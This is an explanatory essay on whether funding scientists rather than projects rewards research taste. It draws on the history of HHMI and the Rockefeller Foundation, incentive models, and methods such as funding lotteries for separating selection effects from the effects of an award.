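# Funding People Rather Than Projects: Does It Reward Research Taste?

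## What does it mean to fund a person rather than a project?

Much of the public money that scientists receive comes as project grants. A scientist describes a piece of work, with its aims, methods and budget, and a panel of other scientists judges whether it deserves support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, spends most of its grant money this way, through an award known as the R01. A smaller group of funders instead choose a scientist whose judgement they trust, pay for several years of research, and let that person decide what to study.

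The best-known of these funders is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American philanthropy. In 2008 it announced that 56 scientists would share more than $600 million, none of it tied to a specific project. HHMI's president, Tom Cech, told the radio programme *Marketplace* that researchers often stumble on leads that differ from what they proposed, and that funding the person frees them to follow those leads (Hobson, 2008).

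In person-based funding, the funder judges the researcher, who is free to choose the work and to change it, whereas for a project grant the funder judges a described piece of work with stated aims.

The case for trusting a researcher this far depends on research taste, which is the ability to choose problems and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing, often without being able to state the reasons in full. W. I. B. Beveridge, a Cambridge professor of animal pathology, described it in a 1957 book on scientific method, in a passage reprinted in *On Scientific Taste* (Popova, 2012). He compared taste to a sense of beauty. A scientist who has it feels that a line of work is worth following but may see only vague hints of where it leads. In his view, taste also helps scientists recognise a promising clue, drop a hypothesis that needs too many modifications, and form a view of a new discovery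 before the evidence is decisive. He thought that people differ in natural taste but can train it, for instance by reading how others made their discoveries.

Beveridge also held that only results show whether someone's taste is reliable. This is a problem for funders, who have to decide before the results exist and cannot expect a full explanation from the applicant. Researchers face the same difficulty in the laboratory. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, suggests in *Research Taste Exercises* that a learner list some research ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, because properly testing one idea often takes several months and a mentor's opinion is a quicker proxy. The ratings are only as good as the mentor's judgment. A funder who asks a few eminent scientists about a candidate is doing much the same exercise, except that the answers may affect whether the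 candidate gets a salary.

A funder can directly see a researcher's standing, meaning their prior status and network position: prizes, employers, mentors, and acquaintance with the people who make funding decisions. Standing is some evidence of taste, since years of good choices tend to earn prizes and good posts, but a famous supervisor or a lucky early result can earn them too. A funder who believes he is backing taste may therefore be backing standing, and an outsider who sees only the list of winners will struggle to tell which it was.

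### Five choices inside one slogan

Gerald Rubin, an HHMI vice-president, used the heading "People, Not Projects" in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives to describe what the institute invests in. This approach combines five choices that a funder could make separately.

The most obvious difference between funding a person and funding a project is whether the funder judges a career, a plan, or some mixture of the two. According to a long review on the blog Nintil, an applicant to HHMI sends a CV and a broad research summary of about 3,000 words, while a sample R01 application runs to more than five times that.

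Awards to people often last longer than project grants, as people tend to assume, but they don't have to. Mark Walport, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, praised fellowships as a way of backing individuals. Yet the postdoctoral fellowships he gives as an example in *Research grants* (Walport, 2009) last four years, less than the usual five for an R01.

Project grants give researchers more freedom to change their work than the paperwork suggests. Nintil points out that researchers have often done part of the proposed work before they apply, and that they spend part of the money on other things. *Fund the Research-er?*, a short essay on FEBS Network, a site for molecular life scientists, similarly argues that funders have limited control over spending because group leaders divide up grant money at their own discretion.

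The size of an award matters for reasons that have little to do with whether it funds a person or a project. The Rockefeller Foundation's internal memorandum *RF Policy 1941* complained of a drift towards many short-term grants. It estimated that a hundred grants averaging $10,000 took the staff at least five times as much preparation as twenty averaging $50,000, though both add up to $1 million. This argument for fewer, larger grants would apply equally to a foundation that funded only detailed proposals.

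Finally, funders must decide how renewal works. The threat of losing money at any moment discourages slow work, but a funder who can never withdraw support may keep an idle laboratory going for decades. Nearly all funders, including HHMI and NIH, therefore use a fixed term followed by a review. They differ in what they reward at the review and how much failure they tolerate.

These distinctions affect what anyone can learn from a successful scheme. Suppose that scientists with person-based awards do better work than similar scientists with project grants. If the longer term explains the difference, a government could lengthen its project grants and keep its panels as they are. If the forgiving review explains it, the government could change the review. The slogan about funding people describes the cause only if the difference comes from judging the scientists themselves.

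### Where real schemes fall

Nintil describes two extremes. In pure project funding, the scientist promises a specific result that everyone roughly knows is achievable, and the funder stops paying if the work misses its goals. In pure person funding, the scientist receives every assistant and instrument he wants, for life, with no reviews and no duty to publish. Hardly anyone has worked this way. Nintil's closest example is Alfred Loomis, who had no funder to satisfy because he paid for one of the best-equipped laboratories in America with his own Wall Street profits.

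Other grants fund a mixture of person and project. Project proposals usually carry the applicant's name, and FEBS Network's essay concedes that reputation will therefore count, however a panel describes its decision. A panel that scores a proposal higher because of the applicant's name is partly funding the person.

Schemes that fund people can also judge projects. When Wellcome announced in 2009 that it would replace its project grants with investigator awards, Corbyn (2009), in *A Wellcome break from the funding treadmill*, reported the questions that Walport wanted applicants to answer. They were to describe their track record, their research question and why it was important, roughly how they would tackle it, how long it would take, and what resources it would need. Only the first of these is about the person. HHMI would likewise be judging a project if it turned down a gifted scientist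 because it doubted the value of what she planned to study.

One blogger, writing at Nintil, guesses that funding is roughly 80% project and 20% person at NIH, 30% project and 70% person at HHMI, and 10% project and 90% person at Venture Research, a scheme that Donald Braben ran for the oil company BP. The ordering is plausible, and it seems right that no funder is entirely one or the other.

Nintil also separates the question of whom or what to fund from how the funder chooses. A foundation could choose people by citation counts, or even by lottery, without meeting any of them. In practice, person-based funders have relied on meetings and private opinion.

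### Warren Weaver and selection by acquaintance

Before the Second World War, the large private foundations were the main patrons of academic science in the United States. In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies deliberately avoided choosing individual scientists. They paid for buildings and endowments at strong universities and let committees of the National Research Council pick the fellows. According to Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), the trustees feared the accusation that rich men were dictating the course of research, and some leading officers regarded grants to individual investigators as academic charity. A reorganisation in 1928 changed the policy, and the Rockefeller Foundation's officers began to decide which scientists and work to support.

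Warren Weaver, a mathematician, ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1959. He wanted to bring the tools of physics and chemistry into biology, and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology" for the result. To find people who could do this work, he and his staff made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in America and 17 European countries in the first three years, by the foundation's own count. Officers wrote up their conversations in diaries, which often included information that scientists had given in confidence, and the foundation kept the diaries confidential.

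*A postwar guide to winning a science grant* (Barany, 2018) describes a 1946 booklet in which Weaver set out his methods for new officers. He advised them to get to know scientists in their laboratories and homes, and to sit on a stool and smoke with a candidate instead of holding a formal interview. They should give meals rather than accept them, to avoid owing anyone. They should hide their influence by referring to a committee that did not exist, and never explain a rejection.

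Weaver distrusted letters of recommendation, which he compared to buying from a catalogue. In extracts reproduced by Nintil, he argues that a referee expects the backers of rival candidates to keep quiet about faults, so he does the same in fairness to his own candidate, and all the letters end up full of praise. Weaver instead wanted to build trust with many hard-headed scientists over years, and to talk with them about young researchers so continually that the reports in the files could be checked against one another. He also thought an officer should back only candidates of unquestioned excellence and reject any candidate he hesitated over.

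This method has real merits for detecting taste, because many private opinions, gathered over years from people with no particular candidate to promote, should be more candid than three letters. But the officers also considered other things. To show why a candidate's personal qualities counted, Weaver told of a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who swore so violently and bathed so seldom that he could not find a job. Weaver also estimated that a woman's scientific career would last perhaps half as long as a man's, and concluded that a woman needed a considerably stronger case. He wrote that race and religion were irrelevant in themselves, but that an officer should care if they threatened to limit a candidate's effectiveness as a future leader. Barany concludes that because other people's prejudice held some scientists back, the foundation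 felt obliged to prefer those who were already privileged. Weaver wanted grantees who would influence their fields, and standing helps to predict influence, so the officers deliberately took standing into account.

Kohler found few conventional biochemists among the recipients of Weaver's grants in biochemistry and biophysics. The older leaders of American biochemistry were absent, and most of the money went to chemists, physicists, physiologists and other outsiders. Some of these outsiders were very eminent, such as Niels Bohr, who already had a Nobel Prize. Still, it would be too hasty to call the result an old boys' club, because a funder who merely followed rank within the discipline would have chosen different people.

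Although Weaver chose people through acquaintance, he preferred to fund them with what the foundation called a "project-grant", about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, for a specific piece of work within his programme. Kohler notes that he could often discreetly influence its content. The foundation abolished the flexible grants that universities had spent as they liked. So the most famous example of personal selection used short, modest and directed awards, and it relied on Weaver's taste at least as much as his grantees'. Simon Flexner ran the separate Rockefeller Institute, where department heads had complete freedom. He objected in 1934 that such a programme would tempt scientists into topics for the sake of the grants.

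The Rockefeller Archive Center lists Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on genes and metabolism among the research Weaver supported. These successes are weak evidence of his judgement unless we also know which grants failed and which candidates he turned away. Kohler also argues that new physical techniques were almost certain to yield striking results when applied to old biological problems. Weaver's success may have owed as much to his choice of field as to his ability to judge people.

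His approach outlived him in a weaker form. Several people who set up the postwar government agencies had dealt with the private foundations and adopted some of their habits. As budgets grew, panels and procedures replaced much of the personal judgement, but Barany notes that the US National Science Foundation still told its graduate fellowship panels to fund the person, not the project.

### Alignment research, and three claims to keep apart

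Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. AI companies do much of it themselves. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a few philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund. They rely on grantmakers, who investigate applicants and recommend or decide grants. Some donors also use regrantors, individuals who each receive a budget to give away at their own discretion. Alignment researchers have their own terms for discussing taste. *Research Taste*, by Arnold and patrickdward on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for the field's researchers, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The field is young, and many applicants have little finished work to show.

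The usual argument for person-based funding, in genetics as in alignment research, conflates three claims that could each be true or false independently.

- Funders can pick people with taste. This is a claim about the funder's eye. It fails if the funder is really responding to standing, or to luck.
- Freedom lets taste work. This is a claim about the terms of the award, and it could hold even if funders chose at random among competent applicants.
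- Awards confer prestige. A famous award may bring its holder students, invitations, citations and further grants, whether or not the research gets any better.

Suppose a scientist wins a prestigious investigator award and her papers then get twice as many citations as before. The funder may have noticed that she was about to do her best work anyway. The award may have given her the freedom to drop a dull project for a good one. Or its prestige may have led other scientists to read her more.

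## Why might trusting a researcher's judgement produce better research?

The theory behind person-based funding is about when a scientist should drop a dull project with fairly dependable results for a promising one, and what might stop her. It assumes that some valuable lines of research look worse at the start than the conventional alternative, and that researchers avoid those lines if an early failure would end their funding. It also assumes that the researcher can tell better than a panel which of them deserve a try, and that if the funder leaves her alone, she will use that knowledge for ends the funder shares.

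### Why a funder might pay for failure

Suppose a researcher has two periods of work ahead of her. A safe line of research yields 1 in each period, for a total of 2. A new line has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, it yields 3 in each period, and if it doesn't, it yields nothing in the first period.

Over the first period alone, the new line is the worse bet, since 0.3 × 3 is only 0.9. But she learns something by trying it. If she can return to the safe line after a failure, exploring is worth

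0.3 × (3 + 3) + 0.7 × (0 + 1) = 2.5.

She gives up 0.1 in the first period and expects to gain 0.6 in the second.

Now suppose the funder stops paying anyone who fails in the first period. Exploring is then worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 to her, so she should stay with the safe line. She would try a new line only if its chance of working were better than one in three, compared with 20% if she had the right to return to the safe line. The threat of losing her funding harms science by discouraging her from trying new lines. Dismissing her may do little further harm, because the funder can hire somebody else to do the safe work.

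She also needs to know after the first period whether the new line has worked. If nobody can tell by then, staying with it throughout is worth 1.8 and going back after one period is worth 1.9, both less than never trying it.

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso modelled this problem more generally, mainly with company managers in mind. In each of two periods, an employee can shirk, use a conventional method whose chance of success is known, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method is less likely to succeed the first time, but a single success makes it look better than the conventional one. The employer sees only whether the employee succeeded, not which method he used or whether he worked at all.

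An employer who wants an employee to try the new method should pay nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. The best contract in Manso's model pays for success in the second period, so an employee who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is radical enough, an early failure is better evidence of exploration than two successes in a row, and the employer may do best to pay for the failure itself.

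The employer also has to commit in advance. Manso shows that a series of one-period contracts cannot reproduce this scheme, and that in some cases no such series would persuade the employee to explore. This is an argument for longer research awards as well as more forgiving ones. People also have to believe the promise. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the bank, which would not accept them if they failed too often.

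Manso argues that the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people towards the conventional method. An employer who wants exploration may still do well to dismiss people readily if their main temptation is to shirk. If they are more tempted to stick to the conventional method, he may need to promise to keep people he would later prefer to dismiss. Manso gives academic tenure as an example.

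Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Subjects whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy, than subjects on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The fixed wage also tolerated failure, so security worked better when people had something to gain at the end. The best-known test on working scientists compares HHMI investigators with NIH grantees.

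This model doesn't require the employer to pick talented people, so it supports patient terms for project grants just as well. The case for choosing people by their judgement needs a further argument about what researchers know that panels don't.

### What the researcher knows

Some discoveries are impossible to describe beforehand. Azoulay and Li (2022) argue in *Scientific Grant Funding* that grants suit research whose solution a funder cannot specify in advance. Their example is Ronald Rivest, who as a young assistant professor at MIT received a US National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used the money to develop the RSA cryptosystem, which laid the foundation for secure commerce on the internet. The agency did not anticipate this, and Rivest may not have either. The example supports giving researchers room to pursue unexpected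 ideas, but it doesn't show that they can predict discoveries better than a panel.

Mario Capecchi's story comes closer to showing that. In 1980 Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two, which built on his earlier work. The third was to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought this had almost no chance, because the DNA he introduced would have to find its matching sequence somewhere in the cell's genome. NIH funded the application but advised him to drop the third project. By his own account, he put nearly all the money into it, knowing he would lose the grant if he had no good data by renewal. The method worked, and in 1984 the reviewers renewed his funding and told him they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for the work.

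Capecchi's story supports trusting researchers, but he had a project grant, and its loose enforcement gave him the freedom he needed. Some applicants reportedly use grants for finished work to pay for new ideas, which researchers interviewed for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* considered problematic. Capecchi's story is also famous because his gamble paid off, while scientists who ignored their reviewers and found nothing have less reason to talk about it.

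In the two-period example, suppose the researcher thinks the new line has a 0.3 chance of working and the panel thinks it has a 0.1 chance. If she is right, exploring is worth 2.5, and a veto by the panel loses 0.5. If the panel is right, exploring is worth only 1.5, and letting her explore loses 0.5. So trusting her gives better results on average if she is right in more than half of such disagreements.

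Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, explain why panels might turn down these projects. They assume that scientists value a result by how much it changes beliefs, and imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70% of scientists are almost certain that there is no life and 30% are almost certain that there is. The result is worth 1 to a scientist who learns they were wrong and 0 to one who hears what they already believed.

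Suppose 30% of researchers in a field believe in Martian life and 70% don't. A believer expects an experiment testing for it to change the minds of 70% of her colleagues, so its value to her as a publication is 0.7. For a nonbeliever, the value is 0.3. If the members of a grant panel care only about what they themselves will learn, they value the experiment at 0, since each expects it to confirm what they already think. If they care about what the whole field will learn, their average valuation is (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42.

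A researcher who wants to publish looks for questions where she is confident of one answer and her colleagues mostly, but not completely, believe another. She can't use that confidence in a proposal, because reviewers predict the result from their own beliefs and tend to favour questions they consider open. Funding the person lets her skip this review and be judged only on the finished work.

However, if the believer in Martian life is wrong, her experiment will change the minds of 30% of the field instead of 70%. Gross and Bergstrom say that they are describing how review shapes research, and that they can't yet judge whether the effect is good or bad for science. A funder gains from a researcher's private beliefs only if they are more accurate than the panel's, which is roughly what it means for her to have research taste.

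Some evidence suggests that panels discourage risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock evaluations and found that a proposal's risks predicted their scores more strongly than its strengths did. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five project grants with three Spinoza prizes, Dutch awards that winners can spend on research of their choice. Applicants for the project grants included risky elements in their proposals, but placed them where they could fail without endangering the rest. This is what one would expect from people writing for a cautious panel, though eight awards are too few to settle much.

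An agency could make its panels bolder while still funding projects. Agencies usually average reviewers' scores, which counts against a proposal that some reviewers love and others hate. But in a choice experiment described in *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects that reviewers disagreed about.

### Idleness, stubbornness and early stopping

A researcher who has published nothing after five years may have taken a sensible risk, or may have done very little work. In the model that Gross and Bergstrom (2024) present in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, the scientific community can see publications but not effort or risk. It has to give greater rewards to researchers who publish than to those who don't, or nobody would work hard, but this also penalises anyone whose risky project fails.

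In their main numerical example, scientific output is highest, at 0.25 per researcher, when everyone works at full effort on projects with an even chance of producing nothing publishable. Under the reward system that scientists would choose for themselves, output falls by nearly a fifth, to about 0.203. Much larger rewards for major discoveries could restore the lost output, but would leave scientists worse off because more would end up with little. If the community could see effort, it could reward everyone who worked properly equally, whatever they found, and the problem would disappear.

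On this reasoning, Warren Weaver's visits to laboratories for the Rockefeller Foundation were useful for more than choosing people. An officer who knows a laboratory well can tell a risky project that failed from a year of little work, whereas a panel reading a CV usually can't. A funder who gives freedom from a distance and never checks can't tell either. In an interview for *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK*, one scientist fondly recalled how British heads of department shared out unearmarked research money before 1970. The scientist said that some people used it wisely and some didn't, and that there was no way to know in advance who would.

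Hard-working people can waste money too. In the two-period example, exploring is worth 2.5 only if the researcher gives up the new line once it has failed. If she is too attached to it to stop, exploring is worth 1.8, the same as if the funder had cut her off.

Perhaps funders should stop projects themselves. Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), in *Fostering breakthrough technologies*, modelled funders who can review projects along the way and abandon some of them. In the model, funders get the most exceptional projects by starting a large number and later abandoning a high proportion, whereas they maximise the expected value of the whole portfolio by giving long-term funding to a smaller set chosen at the start. This is a problem for advocates of patient funding, who usually promise breakthroughs. The two aims conflict most when early evaluations are very uncertain but soon improve.

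The numbers from the two-period example illustrate both the argument and the main objection to it. Suppose a funder can pay for 26 periods of work, enough to support 13 researchers for two periods each. If they all explore, and return to the safe line when they fail, the funder can expect about four successes and a total yield of 32.5. The same money could start 20 researchers on new lines and pay for a second period only for those who succeed. The funder could then expect 14 failures, six successes and a total yield of 36, so stopping early produces more successes and more value.

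Nintil objects that funders don't choose from a fixed pool of projects, because researchers propose what they expect funders to support. The 20 researchers know that failure will end their funding, so each prefers safe work. Nobody fails or is dropped, so the same money supports 13 people for two periods of safe work, which yields 26 in total and no breakthroughs.

I expect this objection to matter most when a grant pays for a researcher's salary and staff. If she can easily find other support, the threat is mild and early stopping looks much better. A funder can also remove most of the threat by continuing to employ the researcher after stopping her project.

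### When the researcher wants something else

A researcher may use her better knowledge to pursue aims the funder doesn't share. In Manso's model, some employees find conventional work tedious or enjoy learning new methods, and an employer who needs the conventional work done may have to pay them extra not to explore. A charity that wants someone to repeat an important experiment carefully could have the same difficulty with a brilliant and restless scientist.

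Publication creates a similar problem. The researcher in Gross and Bergstrom's Mars example uses her private beliefs to find results that will surprise her colleagues. This suits a funder who wants to advance the field in general, but if the funder wants a treatment for one disease, the researcher may use the same skill to pick more publishable questions about something else.

Trusting a researcher's judgement therefore produces better research only under fairly demanding conditions. When she and the panel disagree, she has to be right often enough for her successes to outweigh her mistakes. She has to want roughly what the funder wants, work hard without close supervision, and abandon a line of research when the evidence goes against it. The funder has to promise support beyond a first failure, and she has to believe the promise. Long grants that allow for early failure, with a serious review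 at the end, can help with some of this, but they can't give her good judgement. The funder has to identify that in advance, usually from her past work, which is a guide only if people who chose well before tend to choose well again.

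## How can picking good people be told apart from making them better?

Scientists who win prestigious awards usually do well afterwards, whether because the funder chose well or because the award helped them.

Suppose a scheme's grantees write an average of six highly cited papers in the ten years after the award, while the applicants it turned down write three. If we could rerun those years without the award, the same grantees might write five. The one extra paper per grantee that the award caused is the treatment effect. The other two papers in the gap are the selection effect. The grantees would have had that lead without the award because the funder picked abler people.

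6 − 3 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 3) = 1 + 2

Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. Every researcher has an output with the award, Y(1), and an output without it, Y(0), though only one of them ever happens. If E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "among", the observed gap is

E[Y(1) | grantees] − E[Y(0) | others]
= (E[Y(1) | grantees] − E[Y(0) | grantees]) + (E[Y(0) | grantees] − E[Y(0) | others])

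The second line gives the treatment effect on grantees, followed by the selection effect. The equation always holds because it only subtracts and adds back the same number, the five papers the grantees would have written without funding. Nobody observes that number. If it were really three, the award would account for the whole gap, and if it were six, the award would account for none of it.

Scientists who miss out on an award rarely go without funding. Someone who doesn't get an HHMI award may well hold NIH grants, so the treatment effect is the effect of HHMI's support compared with whatever she would have had instead. It also applies only to the scientists the funder chose. Those further down the list might gain more or less, so a foundation can't infer from it what would happen if it doubled the number of awards.

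### Comparisons without a lottery

The easiest approach is to compare grantees with unfunded scientists who look like them on paper. Azoulay and Li suggest using education, graduation year, institutions, earlier funding and field. An analyst can pair each grantee with a similar scientist, or give more weight to the unfunded scientists who most resemble grantees. Either way, she has to assume that nothing outside these records both influenced the funder's choice and affects the scientists' later work.

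That assumption is awkward for person-based funding, because the funder claims to see something the records leave out. If an officer visits two scientists with identical CVs and correctly picks the one with better judgement, a matched comparison will count her later success as an effect of the award. Matching therefore exaggerates the award's effect more when the funder is better at recognising taste. In the example, matching might raise the comparison group's output from three papers to four. The estimated treatment effect would then be two papers, twice the true figure.

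More data may not solve this. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, point to a careful observational study that confirmed the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine. But they note that when researchers at social media companies checked observational methods against real experiments, they found that the methods could still get causes wrong, even with billions of data points.

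Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the grantees wrote four top papers in the ten years before the award and a comparison group wrote two. If the grantees' count then rose by two and the comparison group's by one, the estimated effect of the award is one paper. This estimate is right if the grantees would also have gained one paper without the award. The method removes any fixed advantage the grantees had, even one that their records don't show.

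Comparing grantees with other researchers fails if the grantees were already improving faster, and funders try hard to find people who are. Analysts usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the award, but earlier publications can't reveal an unpublished result that an officer has heard about. The conclusion also depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In percentage terms, both groups grew by 50%, which would imply that the award had no effect.

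Losing finalists make a better comparison group, since they wanted the award and the funder thought them nearly good enough. This comparison assumes that the last round of judging did little to predict how well people would do later. But funders often rely most on interviews and private opinion in that round. If those help predict success, the winners were better than the other finalists before they received the money. Losing finalists may also win another funder's award soon afterwards, which shrinks the measured gap.

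Some funders rank applicants by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. Analysts can then compare applicants just above the line with those just below it, which economists call regression discontinuity. This near-miss comparison assumes that similar applicants fall on one side or the other mostly by chance. Chance does seem to matter a good deal. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an analysis of Australian panel scores which found that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers.

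However, many agencies let staff fund applications out of order, so their judgement may still decide the borderline cases. The comparison also covers only borderline applicants, so it provides little evidence about the people the funder was surest of. It also needs scores and a cutoff, which Warren Weaver didn't have when he chose scientists for the Rockefeller Foundation through personal acquaintance.

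An analyst can also spoil a near-miss comparison by following only the people who apply again. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders, mainly to study the Matthew effect, in which recognition and resources tend to go to those who already have them. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, borderline applicants who failed the first time had a higher citation impact when they reapplied than those who had succeeded. Rejection may have improved them, but RoRI thinks it more likely that rejected scientists tend to reapply when their work has gone well, so the comparison leaves out many whose work went badly.

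### Drawing lots among good applicants

A funder can avoid these problems by choosing at random. Few would fund unqualified scientists at random, so Azoulay and Li suggest screening out weak applications and drawing lots among the rest. Winners and losers then differ only by chance at the start, so the later gap between them estimates the treatment effect, whatever the funder privately knew about them. A partial lottery need not discard much expert judgement. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* argues that reviewers can recognise obviously good and obviously bad applications, but are left with a "messy middle".

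The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to use a lottery, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Since 2013 the council has drawn lots among applicants for its Explorer Grants who pass peer review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published at 0.95 times the rate of the losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43).

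These figures are compatible with the grant cutting publications by a third or raising them by more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive. The trial was valuable mainly because it showed that such a trial was possible.

A more informative trial might have to be very large. Stafford and colleagues outline one for a British health research programme. It would send acceptable applications either to a lottery or to the usual committee, then compare how much patients benefited from the projects each method funded. Because every project compared would be funded, the trial would test whether the committee chooses better than chance, not whether money helps. It would need 264 funded projects out of 1,320 applications to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference (0.4 standard deviations). Collecting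 the applications would take about seven years, and the final results would arrive in year 17 at the earliest.

Breakthroughs are rarer, so detecting an effect on them takes a larger trial still. If 5% of scientists would make one without an award and 10% would with it, a trial would need nearly 600 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have the same 90% chance of detecting the difference, and HHMI's 2008 class had 56.

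Lotteries have spread since the New Zealand experiment, but mostly for small sums. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022, and extended the trial to seed funding for early-career researchers in autumn 2024. It is analysing the results with Clarke and Adrian Barnett, who also worked on the New Zealand trial. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) showed many more applicants and winners from ethnic minorities. This may be a good reason to hold a lottery, but the figures don't yet show how the money affects research. Because different people applied after 2022, comparing grantees from before and after that date can't measure the lottery's effect either.

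*Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) studied a partial lottery for money meant to improve research culture. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has been more cautious. The eight changes it is making to grant assessment from October 2026 don't include a lottery, although one lets programme directors choose assessment methods that suit each scheme.

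With enough winners and losers, these lotteries could show whether a small grant helps a competent applicant. The British Academy's grants are worth £10,000, which is unlikely to change the course of many careers. None of these schemes gives a scientist years of freedom, so they can't test person-based funding, however precise their results. A foundation with 60 acceptable finalists for 30 long awards could run a better test by drawing lots among the finalists it can't rank, then following the losers as carefully as the winners. It would probably need several rounds to learn much.

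Even a perfect lottery measures an award's effect on the scientist, which may differ from its effect on science. Azoulay and Li describe two applicants with similar ideas. If funding lets one publish first, her record improves a great deal, but the field gains little because the other would have done the work anyway.

### What in the award made the difference?

If winning funding causes a researcher to publish one extra paper, the effect could come from money, time, freedom, feedback or prestige. To separate these, a funder would have to vary one, ideally at random among the winners, while keeping the others the same.

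Money is the easiest to vary, since a funder can give some winners larger budgets on the same terms. To isolate the effect of time, the funder could promise some winners three years of support and others seven, at the same annual rate, and compare the projects they begin in the first three years. Over that period both groups would receive the same amount of money and differ only in how long they had been promised support.

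To test the effect of freedom, an experiment would require one group of researchers to get permission before departing from its proposal, and let the other depart without it. Azoulay and Li ask a similar question about the rules at NIH and HHMI, and say that only carefully designed experiments can answer it. Some research on the broader question is under way. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a project by Ohid Yaqub, of the University of Sussex, on whether to fund people or projects and how each affects researchers and their output.

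To test the effect of feedback, a funder could give every winner the same grant and invite half of them to regular meetings with expert critics. The critics would have to be people the scientists already knew, because new critics might also be useful contacts, and the measured effect of feedback would then include some networking.

The anointing effect, the part of a treatment effect that comes from an award's prestige rather than from better research, is harder to remove. In principle a funder could publicise some awards and keep others secret, but winners probably wouldn't agree to leave a famous award off their CVs. An easier test is to look at papers the grantees finished before they won, which the award can't have improved. If citations to those papers rise faster after the award than citations to similar papers by other scientists, prestige is the likely reason, unless the funder chose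 people whose papers were about to be cited more anyway. The extra citations may otherwise have gone to other scientists' work.

### Evidence that a funder can recognise taste

A funder needs evidence of a treatment effect to show that freedom helps scientists, and evidence of a selection effect to show that it can recognise taste. Even a large treatment effect wouldn't show that the funder recognises taste, because it could occur among grantees chosen at random. The comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees, for instance, is designed to remove selection in order to measure what HHMI's support does, so a good result is little evidence that HHMI can choose people well.

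To measure selection, analysts need to compare people who received the same treatment. A partial lottery makes this possible with little extra effort, because neither the shortlisted applicants who lose the draw nor the applicants the panel screened out receive an award. If those who lose the draw go on to do better work than those screened out, the panel could tell stronger applicants from weaker ones. In the example, if the shortlisted applicants were as able as the grantees, those who lost the draw would write five papers each, and those screened out would write three.

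Analysts can also compare two groups that both received money. In 2009, a US stimulus law let NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 project grants that would normally have missed its funding cutoff. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants that met the cutoff, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

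Staff discretion, which is closer to what person-based funders rely on, did badly in a study that Azoulay and Li describe. NIH staff sometimes overrode the ranking of applicants for a postdoctoral fellowship. The applicants they promoted later won less research funding than those they passed over, even though only the promoted applicants received the fellowship. The staff may have been looking for something other than future grant income.

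Wang's own study concerns papers rather than people, but it follows rejected work, which is a rare advantage. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for rejected as well as accepted papers. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had about 10% more places. Papers with the highest average scores later did better than a random draw. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random draw, and their mean citation percentile was 7.75 points lower than that of the papers with the highest average scores.

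This weakens the case that a lone champion sees what a panel misses. But these reviewers were judging finished papers, not people or plans. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and the others may differ. Citations may also undervalue the unusual work that a champion is trying to rescue.

Even a clear selection effect doesn't show that a funder has taste. A funder who chose everyone from three rich laboratories would probably see them outperform other applicants with or without an award. A fair test would check whether the funder's choices predict success better than a simple forecast from prizes, employers and past papers. If such a forecast predicted that the grantees in the example would write four papers unfunded, information in their CVs would account for one of the two papers in the selection effect, and only the other could reflect the funder's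 taste.

Advocates of person-based funding often make a stronger claim, that freedom helps most when it goes to people with taste. To test this, a funder would have to assign unrestricted awards at random among its favourites, and do the same among applicants it considered merely competent. If the favourites gained a paper each and the others gained nothing, the scheme would depend on careful selection. If both groups gained the same, freedom would work for any competent scientist, and the funder could put much less effort into choosing.

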